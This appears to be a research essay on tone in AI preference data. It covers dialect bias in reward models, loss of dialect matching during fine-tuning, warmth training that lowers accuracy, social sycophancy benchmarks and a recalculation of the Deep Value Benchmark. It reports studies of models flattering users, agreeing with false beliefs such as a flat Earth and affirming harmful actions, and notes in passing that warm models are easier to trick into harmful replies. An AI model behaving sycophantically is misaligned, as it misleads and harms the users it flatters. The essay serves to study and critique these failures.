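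Many such judgments rest on what linguists call standard-language ideology, which Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Answering in the User's Variety* as the view that one variety of a language is correct and the others are errors. African American English has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, so following them is no more a mistake than spelling "color" the American way. But schools and employers reward the standard variety, and people come to associate it with competence. A dialect's indexical field, the set of qualities listeners associate with it, can therefore include prejudices about its speakers.

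These prejudices can distort judgments of tone. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) notes that outsiders often hear African American English as obscene or offensive, and that earlier research found automatic toxicity detectors more likely to flag tweets written in it. A classifier like the one LMArena used for sentiment control could similarly label a friendly reply in African American English as hostile.

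People can prefer Standard English without being prejudiced. A patient may find it easier to understand, and a job applicant who doesn't share an employer's prejudice may still want a cover letter written in it because of what the employer will think.

### When a demand for civility silences a complaint

A preference for polite wording can also do harm when people use it to decide whose complaints to hear. Calhoun worries that norms of civility determine who gets a civil response, and a well-known example is Greensboro, North Carolina, where Black students began the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960. In *Civilities and Civil Rights* (1980), the historian William Chafe argued that the city's white leaders prided themselves on courtesy and would discuss segregation politely, but did little to end it. They also treated open protest as bad manners, so Black residents could lose their chance to be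 heard by protesting, even though courtesy got them nowhere.

The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose the clinic cancels on Mrs Rao for the fourth time and she writes an angry message. If the manager replies that the clinic will look into it once she writes more politely, the conversation is now about her manners. The people treated worst are often the angriest, so a clinic that responds only to calm complaints will tend to miss the serious ones.

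Receptionists deserve courtesy too, and a clinic can fairly ask a patient to stop insulting them while it investigates the cancellations. The objection is to making politeness a condition of being heard, especially when the people who set the condition also caused the complaint.

If annotators regularly choose the gentler of two draft complaints, a reward model could learn that gentler writing is better. A language model trained with that reward model might then soften a user's letter when the user has good reason to be blunt.

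### Reward models and African American English

Mire and colleagues tested how reward models handle African American English, which they call African American Language. They started with 1,843 requests from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each request with a better and a worse reply. Nearly all of the text was in what they call White Mainstream English. They used software to translate the requests and replies into African American English, applying ten grammar rules and ten rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They then gave both versions to 17 reward models.

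All 17 models picked the better reply less often in the translated version. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the reply that gave a number when the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored the mainstream version of a reply higher than its translation, with moderate to large effects (0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations). All 17 models did this even when the request was in African American English, so a preference for replies that match the request's dialect does not fully explain the result.

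The translations make these results harder to interpret. Speakers of African American English who checked the spelling software's output rated it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated reply contained "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model may mark down as a typo. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets. Six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant difference. These texts came without requests and looked little like chatbot replies, so they are not an ideal test either. But the mixed result suggests that the dialect replies scored lower partly because the translations were awkward.

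### What training does to informal and dialect speakers

Kou and colleagues tracked ten lineages of open models through training. Each lineage consists of the versions of a model that its developers released after each stage following initial training. Several lineages are different sizes of the same model family. Typically, the model first learns from example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then from preference data. All ten lineages used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model using pairs of chosen and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

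The researchers wrote each of 287 requests in Standard American English, in informal and formal versions of it, and in six other varieties. These included British and Australian English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They measured how far the model's replies moved toward the user's way of writing, ignoring words copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies to two versions of a request differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all.

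OLMo-2-7B's score for informal wording fell from 0.413 before fine-tuning to 0.039 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.009 after the preference stage. Most of the fall came before the model saw any preference data. The starting score also depends on how the researchers prompted the untuned model, and a different prompt gave only 0.023. The evidence about the preference stage is more secure because the prompt stayed the same and matching of informal wording fell at that stage in all ten lineages. Matching of British spelling fell in nine of them.

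OLMo-2-7B still matched users' formal tone after the preference stage, scoring 0.141, so a user who writes formally gets a somewhat more formal reply, while one who writes casually gets much the same reply as everyone else. The model hardly matched African American grammar even before fine-tuning (0.022), but it could produce the dialect when asked, using its features at about 57% of their rate in authentic text.

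If a model answers everybody in Standard English, it may seem that training treated all dialects alike. To check this, Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one with the user's dialect features and one without, and measured how much each training stage changed the probability of each reply:

matching bonus = (matched − standard, for a dialect speaker) − (matched − standard, for a Standard English speaker)

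Each term is the change in the logarithm of the reply's probability, averaged over its tokens. A negative bonus means that training discouraged the dialect reply more when the user spoke that dialect. For OLMo-2-7B, the preference stage gave African American English a bonus of −0.018. Over a reply of 100 tokens, this adds up to −1.8, which makes the odds of the matched reply against the standard one about a sixth of what they would have been if training had had the same effect for both users.

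The bonus for African American English was negative in nine of the ten lineages. After the researchers adjusted for reply length and how likely the model already was to write each reply, British and Australian spelling did better than African American English and Singlish in all ten. The bonus for British spelling was usually close to zero, so training had little effect on it but discouraged the other varieties.

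Several things limit what this comparison shows about prejudice:

- The researchers added it after registering their plans. The analysis they had registered gave a clear result in only two lineages.
- It compares spelling with features that are mostly grammatical or lexical, so social prestige may not be the cause.
- The same contrast appeared after supervised fine-tuning in the lineages where the researchers could check.
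- In the two preference datasets they examined, fewer than 1% of requests contained detectable dialect.

In the dataset for OLMo-2-7B, the chosen and rejected replies to those few requests also contained almost the same amount of African American English. So the updates probably don't come from annotators repeatedly rejecting replies in the dialect. A model can apparently learn to disfavour a dialect from data that hardly contains it. The developers of Zephyr, one of the ten models, used ratings by GPT-4 instead of human choices.

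Some of Kou and colleagues' registered predictions failed. They expected the gap between prestigious and stigmatised varieties in the replies to grow most at the preference stage, but it shrank during training in all ten lineages because the models came to match everyone less. They also expected dialect speakers to get more formal replies than equally informal speakers of Standard English. After the preference stage, replies to dialect speakers were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons and more formal in none.

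Another failed prediction was that adding preference pairs in which the dialect reply wins would steadily increase matching. Up to 20,000 extra pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features outside the training set. With 60,000, a third of the data, matching rose, but the model also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English. The researchers then designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs, which also penalise overdoing it:

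| User's request | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In dialect | About as much dialect as the user | Standard English |
| In dialect | About as much dialect as the user | Dialect features in every sentence |
| In Standard English | Standard English | Dialect features in every sentence |

Training a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on these pairs raised the matching score for features outside the training set by 0.173, compared with 0.043 for the simpler pairs, and added almost no dialect to replies for Standard English users. But the model missed three of the five targets the researchers had set in advance. In replies to speakers of African American English, the trained features were only 17% as dense as in the user's own writing. The amount of dialect did not closely match the user's, and the model kept using some dialect after users asked for Standard English. On a larger model,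 Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.017.

It is also unclear how many dialect speakers want this. Kou and colleagues leave the decision to them, and cite research in which Black American participants preferred mainstream English in formal settings and were more open to African American English in informal ones. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used Standard English. A Black patient may reject a clinic's chatbot that says "your appointment been cancelled" because a machine imitating her dialect feels like mockery. Her choice would look the same in the data as that of someone who thinks the dialect is bad English.

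### Does warmth make models less accurate?

Training a model to be warm may make it less likely to correct people when they are wrong, even though a preference for warmth seems safer because it doesn't insult anyone.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the exact meaning and facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original model on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

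The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The table shows how much higher their error rates were than those of the original models:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports error rate increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. But even 7.4 points is a lot when the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. In one example, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

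The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. Except for Llama-8B on one test, the warm models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

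The change in tone was more than "cosmetic", the word used by the Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work. The warm style included validating language as well as empathy, informal wording and words like "we", and a model that learns to validate what users say may well learn to agree with them. The study is good evidence that these features together reduce accuracy, but it can't show whether "I'm sorry you're feeling low" would do so without the validation. The published title also makes a weaker claim than the preprint's, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

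Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the training data, whatever its tone. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on the original replies as well as on warm versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
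| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama, trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama, medicine | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen, trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen, medicine | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek, medicine | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Both kinds of training reduced accuracy in every row. Warm replies did worse than the original ones in four rows, better in four and the same in one, so warmth explains little of the drop in accuracy here.

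This doesn't refute Ibrahim and colleagues. Their cold models were trained on the same conversations as their warm ones and did not get much worse, which is hard to explain if the conversations were the problem. But they ran that check on larger models, using about a tenth as many conversations. Heavy training on old ChatGPT conversations may damage a small model whatever the tone, while lighter training damages a larger model mainly when the replies are warm. To settle this, someone would have to train the larger models on the original, unrewritten replies.

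Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the test questions. Training them to be warm everywhere barely changed most of the factual scores, but it lowered all three models' scores on an honesty test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. The test has only 125 questions. In the earlier experiment, the warm models had scored higher on it than those trained on the original replies, so the effect seems to depend on the training data.

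Their experiments suggest that more specific instructions can prevent some of the loss in accuracy. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it got its highest trivia score. But none of their instructions fixed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Even with the best instructions, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time.

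Cheung and Yang (2026) ask a similar question about safety in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They report that training models to be warm makes them easier to trick into harmful replies, and test whether this is inherent in empathy or results from how researchers build the data.

### Face and social sycophancy

Sycophancy is easy to recognise when a user says something false, but harder when a user asks for advice, because there may be no correct answer to compare the reply with. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by borrowing the idea of face from politeness theory and defining social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. A model can do this by praising a user who has behaved badly (positive face) or by withholding a correction the user needs (negative face).

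Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, compares models' replies with human ones. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, eight models preserved face much more often than people did:

| Behaviour | Kind of face | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassures without criticising | Positive | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged, indirect wording | Negative | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking | Negative | 53% | 17% |
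| Accepts the assumptions in the question | Negative | 90% | 60% |

A separate test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models told users they had done nothing wrong in 42% of the cases where the top comment had blamed them. One user had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the human reply pointed out that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

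The published version, *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models and found an average gap of 45 percentage points between models and people. Some models are more prone to this than others. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

Only two of the five behaviours, reassurance and indirect wording, are matters of tone, and "too much" is hardest to define for these two. People who give advice online can be brusque, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human replies as correct. Hedging is also a normal form of negative politeness. If the clinic's assistant writes "You might want to ring the pharmacy" instead of "Ring the pharmacy", this may only show that the decision is the patient's. The Reddit test is stronger evidence of sycophancy because it includes an independent judgment that the user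 did something wrong, even if that judgment comes from one popular comment.

Excessive approval can affect how people behave. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, such a conversation also increased their trust in the model, which gives developers an incentive to keep it sycophantic.

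These effects matter for preference data because a flattering reply often misleads the person who chooses it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues ran ELEPHANT on existing preference datasets and found that the datasets rewarded socially sycophantic behaviour.

A reply can still be respectful without being flattering. Suppose Mrs Rao asks whether she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets because she feels well. One reply begins, "It's wonderful that you're so in tune with your body!", and goes along with the idea. Another reads, "Mrs Rao, I can see why you'd ask, but please keep taking them until you've spoken to your doctor." The second is courteous and takes her question seriously without approving of her plan. If a model can't learn to write the second reply without drifting toward the first, that is a serious problem with its training, but the courtesy in the second reply is still not flattery.

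### Which preferences deserve weight

Philosophers and economists who base ethics on people's preferences have long had to decide which preferences to count. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi argued that we should exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from malice or envy, and otherwise give people what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. His test excludes a preference for Standard English that comes from contempt for other speakers, since contempt is antisocial too. It also excludes a preference for the reply that tells Mrs Rao to trust her body, because she wouldn't want that reply if she knew the risk.

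In the same year, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what we have or do, from external preferences, about what other people should have or do. He argued that counting external preferences can undermine people's claim to equal treatment, since some would get less because others think less of them. His argument applies to dialects because if annotators dislike African American English and a developer trains a reward model on their choices, the result disadvantages people who had no part in those choices.

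But Dworkin's distinction also excludes preferences that seem admirable. Mrs Rao wants her assistant to thank Ms Clarke, the receptionist, and the distinction excludes this preference because it is about how someone else is treated. Harsanyi's rule handles this case better because it excludes ill will but not concern for others.

Either rule applies to tone only if tone carries meaning. If the choice between "has been cancelled" and "been cancelled" conveyed nothing about the writer, nobody could prefer one out of contempt, and if warm wording conveyed nothing about the listener, it couldn't flatter anyone. So the risk of prejudice and flattery is a reason to distrust some preferences about tone, but not to call tone neutral. A developer who can't tell a wish for respect from a wish for flattery may still decide to ignore both. That might be a sensible precaution, but it would mean disregarding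 some preferences that people hold for good moral reasons.

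## Testing whether a tone preference is a value, and what follows for the benchmark

A developer who wants to count some tone preferences and ignore others can't tell them apart using votes alone. The ratings behind the Deep Value Benchmark don't help either, because they were used to sort kinds of preference. The obvious alternative is to ask the people who have the preferences.

### Five questions for a user

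A researcher could use three of the five questions below to ask users about the benchmark's marks of a deep value. The other two are about behaviour. The questions are a new proposal, and nobody has tried them on real users.

1. Reflection: if you thought about it carefully, would you still want to want this tone?
2. Blame: if someone uses the other tone, have they done something wrong, or is it just not to your taste?
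3. Identity: would you be a different sort of person without this preference?
4. Relationship: does your preference change with who is talking to whom?
5. Cost: what would you give up to get the tone you want?

The blame question should describe a concrete case. Almost everyone would say no to "Is it wrong to use first names?", including people who would be angry at a receptionist who kept using their first name after they had asked her to stop.

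The relationship question works because respect depends on the people involved, while simple tastes usually don't. Someone who likes blue Skittles likes them whoever hands them out. If Mrs Rao wants her assistant to address the receptionist as "Ms Clarke" but would find a title absurd in a message to her brother, she cares about more than the sound of titles. A researcher can test this without asking her for a reason, by showing her the same message with different senders and recipients.

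A tone preference that changes with the relationship is evidence that the person cares about respect, but not proof, because some tastes also vary with the company, such as a liking for loud music with friends but not with grandparents. A constant preference isn't evidence that the person doesn't care about respect. The early Quakers said "thou" to everyone, and their preference was a moral one precisely because it didn't vary with rank.

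A researcher could measure the strength of a tone preference by attaching a drawback to the preferred tone. Suppose the clinic's reply with "Mrs Rao" arrives later than the one with "Anita". If she is equally likely to choose either when the delay is ten minutes, the title is worth about a ten-minute wait to her. But strength doesn't show whether the preference is a value. A strong preference can be a matter of taste, as when people pay a lot for good wine, and a patient in pain may accept any tone from a doctor who can see her today and still think rudeness is wrong. It would be more informative to ask whether Mrs Rao would accept a slower assistant because it thanks Ms Clarke, since she gains little from that herself.

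No single question settles whether a preference is a value. The reflection question is closest to the benchmark's main criterion, and someone who wishes they didn't care about titles fails it. But people can also endorse a taste, such as a love of opera, so a moral value needs a yes to the blame question as well. A yes to the identity question adds some weight but shouldn't be required, because many people think they should return library books on time without seeing it as central to who they are. The relationship and cost questions help check the other answers.

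A preference could pass all five and still be a bad one, so passing shows that someone holds the preference as a value but not that a developer should act on it. A snob, for example, may be proud of preferring Standard English, blame people who speak otherwise, think of correct speech as part of who he is, insist on it more from some people than from others, and pay extra for it.

### Formal address, dismissiveness, length and feedback

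The table applies the questions to four features of a response. The answers are predictions, not data.

| Question | Formal address | Avoiding a dismissive tone | Response length | Frequency of feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflection | Yes for some, habit for others | Yes for nearly everyone | Few have a view | Yes when the stakes are high |
| Blame | Yes if the sender ignores a request | Yes | Rarely | Yes if someone withholds important news |
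| Identity | For a few | For many, through self-respect | Hardly ever | Hardly ever |
| Relationship | Changes a lot | Changes little, though friends may tease | Changes more with the task | Changes with who bears the risk |
| Cost | Little for most, a lot for a few | Probably some delay or money | Little beyond the time saved | Depends on the stakes |

The preference against a dismissive tone is the tone preference that is most plausibly a value. Most people would object if a nurse said "as you'd know if you had read the leaflet", whether to them or to another patient. The main exception is people who request that tone, like the Arena users who type "Roast me".

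Response length is closer to pure style, but the reason for preferring a longer answer still matters. A patient may pick the longer of two answers about a medicine because it contains a warning. A researcher could test this by offering her a short answer with the same warning. If she now picks the short one, she chose the longer answer earlier for its warning rather than its length.

Formal address is harder to classify because it is a value for some users and a habit for others. Any single label for it will be wrong for some users. In the German hospital study of elderspeak, only a third of the patients cited respect or appreciation when they explained their preference.

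Frequency of feedback seems more trivial than a title, and Ashkinaze and colleagues use it as a shallow feature in the Deep Value Benchmark's printed example about legal work. But the descriptions in that example give a considerate reason for each option. One agent gives minimal feedback, interrupting only when necessary, so that the lawyers can stay focused, and the other gives frequent feedback so that they can correct mistakes. In politeness theory, fewer interruptions protect the lawyers' negative face, their wish not to be imposed on. A lawyer could reasonably blame an agent that didn't report a filing error, but someone waiting for a parcel is unlikely to have moral views about tracking updates.

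### Reasons for preferring one apology to another

No study has put all five questions to users, but *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a study of apologies, collected people's reasons for preferring one tone to another. It showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. In another, it cited an article that didn't exist. In the third, it got the time of a reservation wrong.

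Participants then chose between two of three apologies. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added how the mistake happened, and the empathic one added how it might have affected Alice. Every version ended with the same correction, so participants weren't choosing between better and worse corrections.

The table shows some of their reasons. The percentages are shares of the occasions on which people chose or rejected each kind of apology.

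| Apology | Reasons for choosing it | Reasons for rejecting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanatory | Gave an explanation (51%), accepted accountability (8%) | Contained unnecessary information (19%), made excuses or shifted blame (12%) |
| Empathic | Acknowledged the effect of the error (26%), was sincere and warm (25%), took responsibility (8%) | Contained unnecessary information (14%), was patronising (3%), grovelled (3%) |
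| Rote | Was short and direct (61%), was good enough for the situation (16%) | Failed to acknowledge the error (4%), seemed insincere (3%) |

Two people could choose the rote apology over the explanatory one, one because it was short and the other because the explanatory apology shifted blame. A preference record would not distinguish them. The first would probably say no to the blame question, while the second was objecting to how the chatbot had treated Alice.

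The preferred apology also depended on the mistake. People favoured the explanatory one for the reservation and the empathic one for the biased career advice, but no apology had a clear lead for the invented article. When explaining the biased advice, the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought it was making excuses. These results fit the idea that people wanted the tone to suit the mistake. A practical explanation is also possible, because knowing about a time-zone mix-up helps Alice avoid another one, while knowing about training data is less useful to her.

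Participants disagreed about whether the career advice called for much of an apology. About 40% of their comments treated it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. One person thought Alice was being "overly sensitive", and another saw "blatant sexism". Each thought someone had behaved badly, and the benchmark associates this kind of disagreement with deep values.

Most participants did not think chatbots have minds. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked them to explain their views, 66% of the comments said chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions. People who credited chatbots with less agency were more likely to choose the empathic apology. Each extra point on the seven-point agency scale was associated with about 13% lower odds of choosing it. The researchers tested many personal traits, so this result could be due to chance, but it suggests that people can want considerate wording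 from a machine they don't believe can be sorry.

The participants judged a fictional exchange, and nobody asked them whether they endorsed their preferences on reflection or what they would give up for them. The study is good evidence that moral reasons influence some choices of tone, but it can't establish how many people hold a tone preference as a value. The popularity of "short and direct" suggests that many choices have simpler explanations.

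### Counting polite words

Ordinary preference data seem to show much less sign that people care about courtesy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 169,000 pairs of chatbot replies. The number of politeness markers in a reply had a correlation of about −0.007 with whether people chose it, which accounts for about 0.005% of the variation in choices. The correlation for positive sentiment was about 0.017.

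If annotators generally preferred replies with more words like "please", we would expect a clearer positive figure, so the result counts against that simple rule. It is weaker evidence about whether they care how a chatbot treats them, partly because a word can be polite in one sentence and rude in another. "Nothing but water after midnight, please" and "Please try reading the leaflet next time" both contain one "please", but the second is rude. The paper doesn't list the markers it counted, so we can't tell how well they would have handled such cases. Another of its measures seems crude, since it classed about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected replies as refusals, which is surprisingly high for a dataset with many harmless requests.

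An average can also hide strong but opposite preferences. If half of the clinic's patients want titles and half want first names, titles will not correlate with choice.

Votes on the discussion site Reddit are a real example of this. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) studied which comments people voted for in 45 of its communities. They had a large language model rewrite comments to contain more or less of a feature, such as politeness, sarcasm or verbosity, while keeping the meaning. They trained small models on the rewritten comments to detect 19 such features, then trained another model to learn how much each feature mattered to each community.

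Verbosity mattered most in r/AskHistorians, where people expect thorough answers (its correlation with votes was 0.12). In r/HighQualityGifs, a community for animated images, the correlation was −0.06. Someone who pooled the two communities could easily conclude that readers don't care about verbosity. Supportiveness mattered most in a community for people with narcissistic parents, and sarcasm mattered most in one for stories of malicious compliance.

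These differences show that tone preferences vary with the audience, but not that anyone in those communities holds such a preference as a value. Most voters were bystanders to the conversations, and no human annotators checked whether the 19 learned features measured what their names suggest.

Hostile wording may be easier to detect in preference data than courtesy. Oprea and Bâra added four measurements to a reward model one at a time. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly picked chosen reply above a randomly picked rejected one, so guessing would score 0.5. A toxicity score helped most, raising the result from 0.74 to 0.80, while length raised it only to 0.77. Toxicity scores respond to obscenity and threats as well as contempt, so they don't measure tone alone. Still, the result fits the prediction that people object to a dismissive tone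 more consistently than they ask for formal marks of respect.

Using all four measurements together raised the result to 0.84. Oprea and Bâra conclude that features that seem weak alone can matter in combination. This may well be true of politeness, but the experiment didn't test it because politeness markers were not among the four measurements.

### Preferences people can't explain

The reflection, blame and identity questions all depend on people being able to explain their preferences. A patient who says "I don't know, it just bothers me when they call me Anita" might do badly on all three and still be responding to something real.

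Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's shared taste written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, law, fiction and humour, together with records of which ones people had voted for, accepted or given prizes. For each task, they compared three ways of predicting the outcome:

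- computer programs that check definite properties, such as whether code passes its tests;
- the same programs plus an AI judge with written criteria, such as "every inference warranted";
- a model that learned directly from the texts and the outcomes, with the criteria as additional information.

If the model that learned directly does better than the written criteria, part of the preference seems to have escaped them. The researchers express the part that the criteria did capture as a share:

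articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories in one Reddit community, the criteria reached an AUC (the measure Oprea and Bâra also used) of 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. The criteria's gain over chance (0.5) was therefore 0.165, about 57% of the full model's 0.292. Across whole fields, this share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Written criteria worked best for experts' selections and worst for community votes, and the gap between the criteria and the full model tended to grow with the number of people judging.

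Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations, such as missing criteria and weak AI judges, and found that these didn't close the gap. They don't claim to have proved that the remainder is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. They studied stories, patents and academic papers, not the tone of chatbots, and counted purely personal preferences as noise, so their results can't explain why Mrs Rao in particular wants her title. Still, the results make it plausible that many people recognise a condescending reply more reliably than they can define one.

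When the researchers made their models rely more on written criteria, the models lost more of the preference that the criteria had missed. If something similar happens with tone, a developer who reduces courtesy to a checklist (use the title, apologise once, say "please") may get replies that satisfy the checklist but still annoy people.

People can't always explain why they prefer a tone, which is another reason to include questions about behaviour. Mrs Rao can choose to be called "Anita" by her nurse and "Mrs Rao" by a new clinic, or wait longer for the version she prefers, without having a theory of respect. But people may find a prejudice just as hard to explain as a wish for respect, so a preference shouldn't get extra credit for being hard to explain.

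### Politeness on both sides of the benchmark

Even without asking users, we can find a problem in how the Deep Value Benchmark sorts preferences. One of its deep values is conformity, taken from Shalom Schwartz. His surveys use politeness as one measure of conformity, along with obedience, self-discipline and honouring parents and elders. His definition includes holding back from actions "likely to upset or harm others". The benchmark's version for AI agents mentions only conforming to current social expectations and norms, but addressing a stranger politely is an ordinary example of that too.

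Form of address, meanwhile, was a candidate for a shallow preference. If it made the final 20, some trials could have looked like this:

| Stage | One agent | The other agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Follows social norms, uses titles (the user always chooses this one) | Considers everyone's welfare, uses first names |
| Test question | Follows social norms, uses first names | Considers everyone's welfare, uses titles |

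A model might infer from the examples that this user likes good manners. In the test question, it would then have a reason to predict that the user prefers the agent that uses titles, because the other agent claims to follow social norms but calls strangers by their first names. The benchmark would count that prediction as following the shallow preference.

A direct clash like this would be rare. If the benchmark sampled 20 feature pairs equally, form of address would appear in about 20 of its 400 combinations. Conformity is one of the two values in 8 of the 50 ordered pairs, so we would expect about three of those 20 combinations to include it. But titles can convey respect whatever the competing values are, so most of the difficulty would remain even if the researchers removed conformity.

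Other features in the benchmark also overlap with its values. In one printed example, the competing shallow features are adaptive and unchanging behaviour, and the unchanging agent is described as not responding to changes in the user's needs. Responding to those needs is close to benevolence, which the benchmark defines as enhancing users' welfare.

To guard against such links, Ashkinaze and colleagues made each value the preferred one in some trials and the rejected one in others, which should balance out accidental associations across the whole test. This prevents titles from always accompanying conformity, but it can't remove their meaning within a particular trial.

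*PrefPalette* sorts features in a similar way. It lists politeness and formality among nine communication norms, and conformity among Schwartz's ten values. Its model predicted votes correctly 83.7% of the time without either group, 84.5% with only the norms, 84.4% with only the values and 84.9% with both. The combined gain is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, as we would expect if the groups partly overlapped. But the gains are small, and random variation between training runs could explain that gap. The norms predicted votes about as well as the values did, which is the more useful result.

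### Recalculating the score

If researchers asked users the five questions and found that some of the benchmark's shallow features were values for those users, the effect on the overall DVGR of 0.30 would depend on what the researchers did with the affected trials.

They could give credit for either answer, because a model would be following some value whichever agent it picked. Let *f* be the share of trials with a misclassified feature. All of those trials would now count as value-based, and the rate for the others would stay at 0.30, assuming that models treat all features alike:

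new rate = 0.30 × (1 − f) + 1 × f = 0.30 + 0.70f

The rate reaches 0.5, the level of random guessing in the original test, when *f* is about 0.29. If the benchmark sampled all 20 feature pairs equally, that value of *f* corresponds to about six misclassified pairs. The table also gives the score for random guessing under the new rule.

| Misclassified pairs (of 20) | Share of trials | New DVGR | Random guessing |
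| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The flaw in this method, as the last column shows, is that random guessing also gets full credit on every affected trial, which raises the score for guessing to 0.50 + 0.50f. With six misclassified pairs, the models score 0.51, while guessing scores 0.65. The models pass 0.5 only because any answer on the affected trials gets full credit.

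It makes more sense to drop the affected trials. The benchmark is supposed to test whether a model follows a value or a shallow feature, and a trial can do that only if one of the options is shallow. If user 3760 regards being kept informed as a matter of respect, the test question sets that value against avoiding harm. A model's answer may then show which value it prioritizes, but not whether it prefers values to shallow features. If models treat all features alike, dropping these trials leaves the DVGR at exactly 0.30, however many we drop.

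Models may not treat all features alike, though. Let *m* be the DVGR on the dropped trials. The rate on the rest is then

remaining rate = (0.30 − f × m) / (1 − f)

Suppose six of the 20 pairs are misclassified. If models followed the deep value in 10% of those trials, their rate on the other 14 pairs is 0.27 / 0.70, or about 0.39. If they followed it in half of those trials, the rate on the other pairs is about 0.21, and if they never followed it, the rate is only 0.43. Dropping misclassified pairs would raise the average to 0.5 only if there were at least eight of them and models always followed the feature instead of the deep value in those trials.

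The main finding of the Deep Value Benchmark therefore holds despite a fair amount of misclassification, but it is less secure for individual models. In the most favourable case, removing only four pairs could raise Gemini 2.0 Flash's DVGR from 0.40 to 0.5, while raising GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.23 to 0.5 would take eleven.

Ashkinaze and colleagues break the DVGR down by model, field, preferred value and number of examples, but not by feature, which would show how far models depart from the assumption of equal treatment. They found that two models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average. Two models that each followed the value in a random 30% of questions would agree only about 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Some questions must therefore lead most models toward the value and others toward the feature. The preferred value explains part of this, since trials about tradition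 had a much higher DVGR than the others, but the features could explain some of it too.

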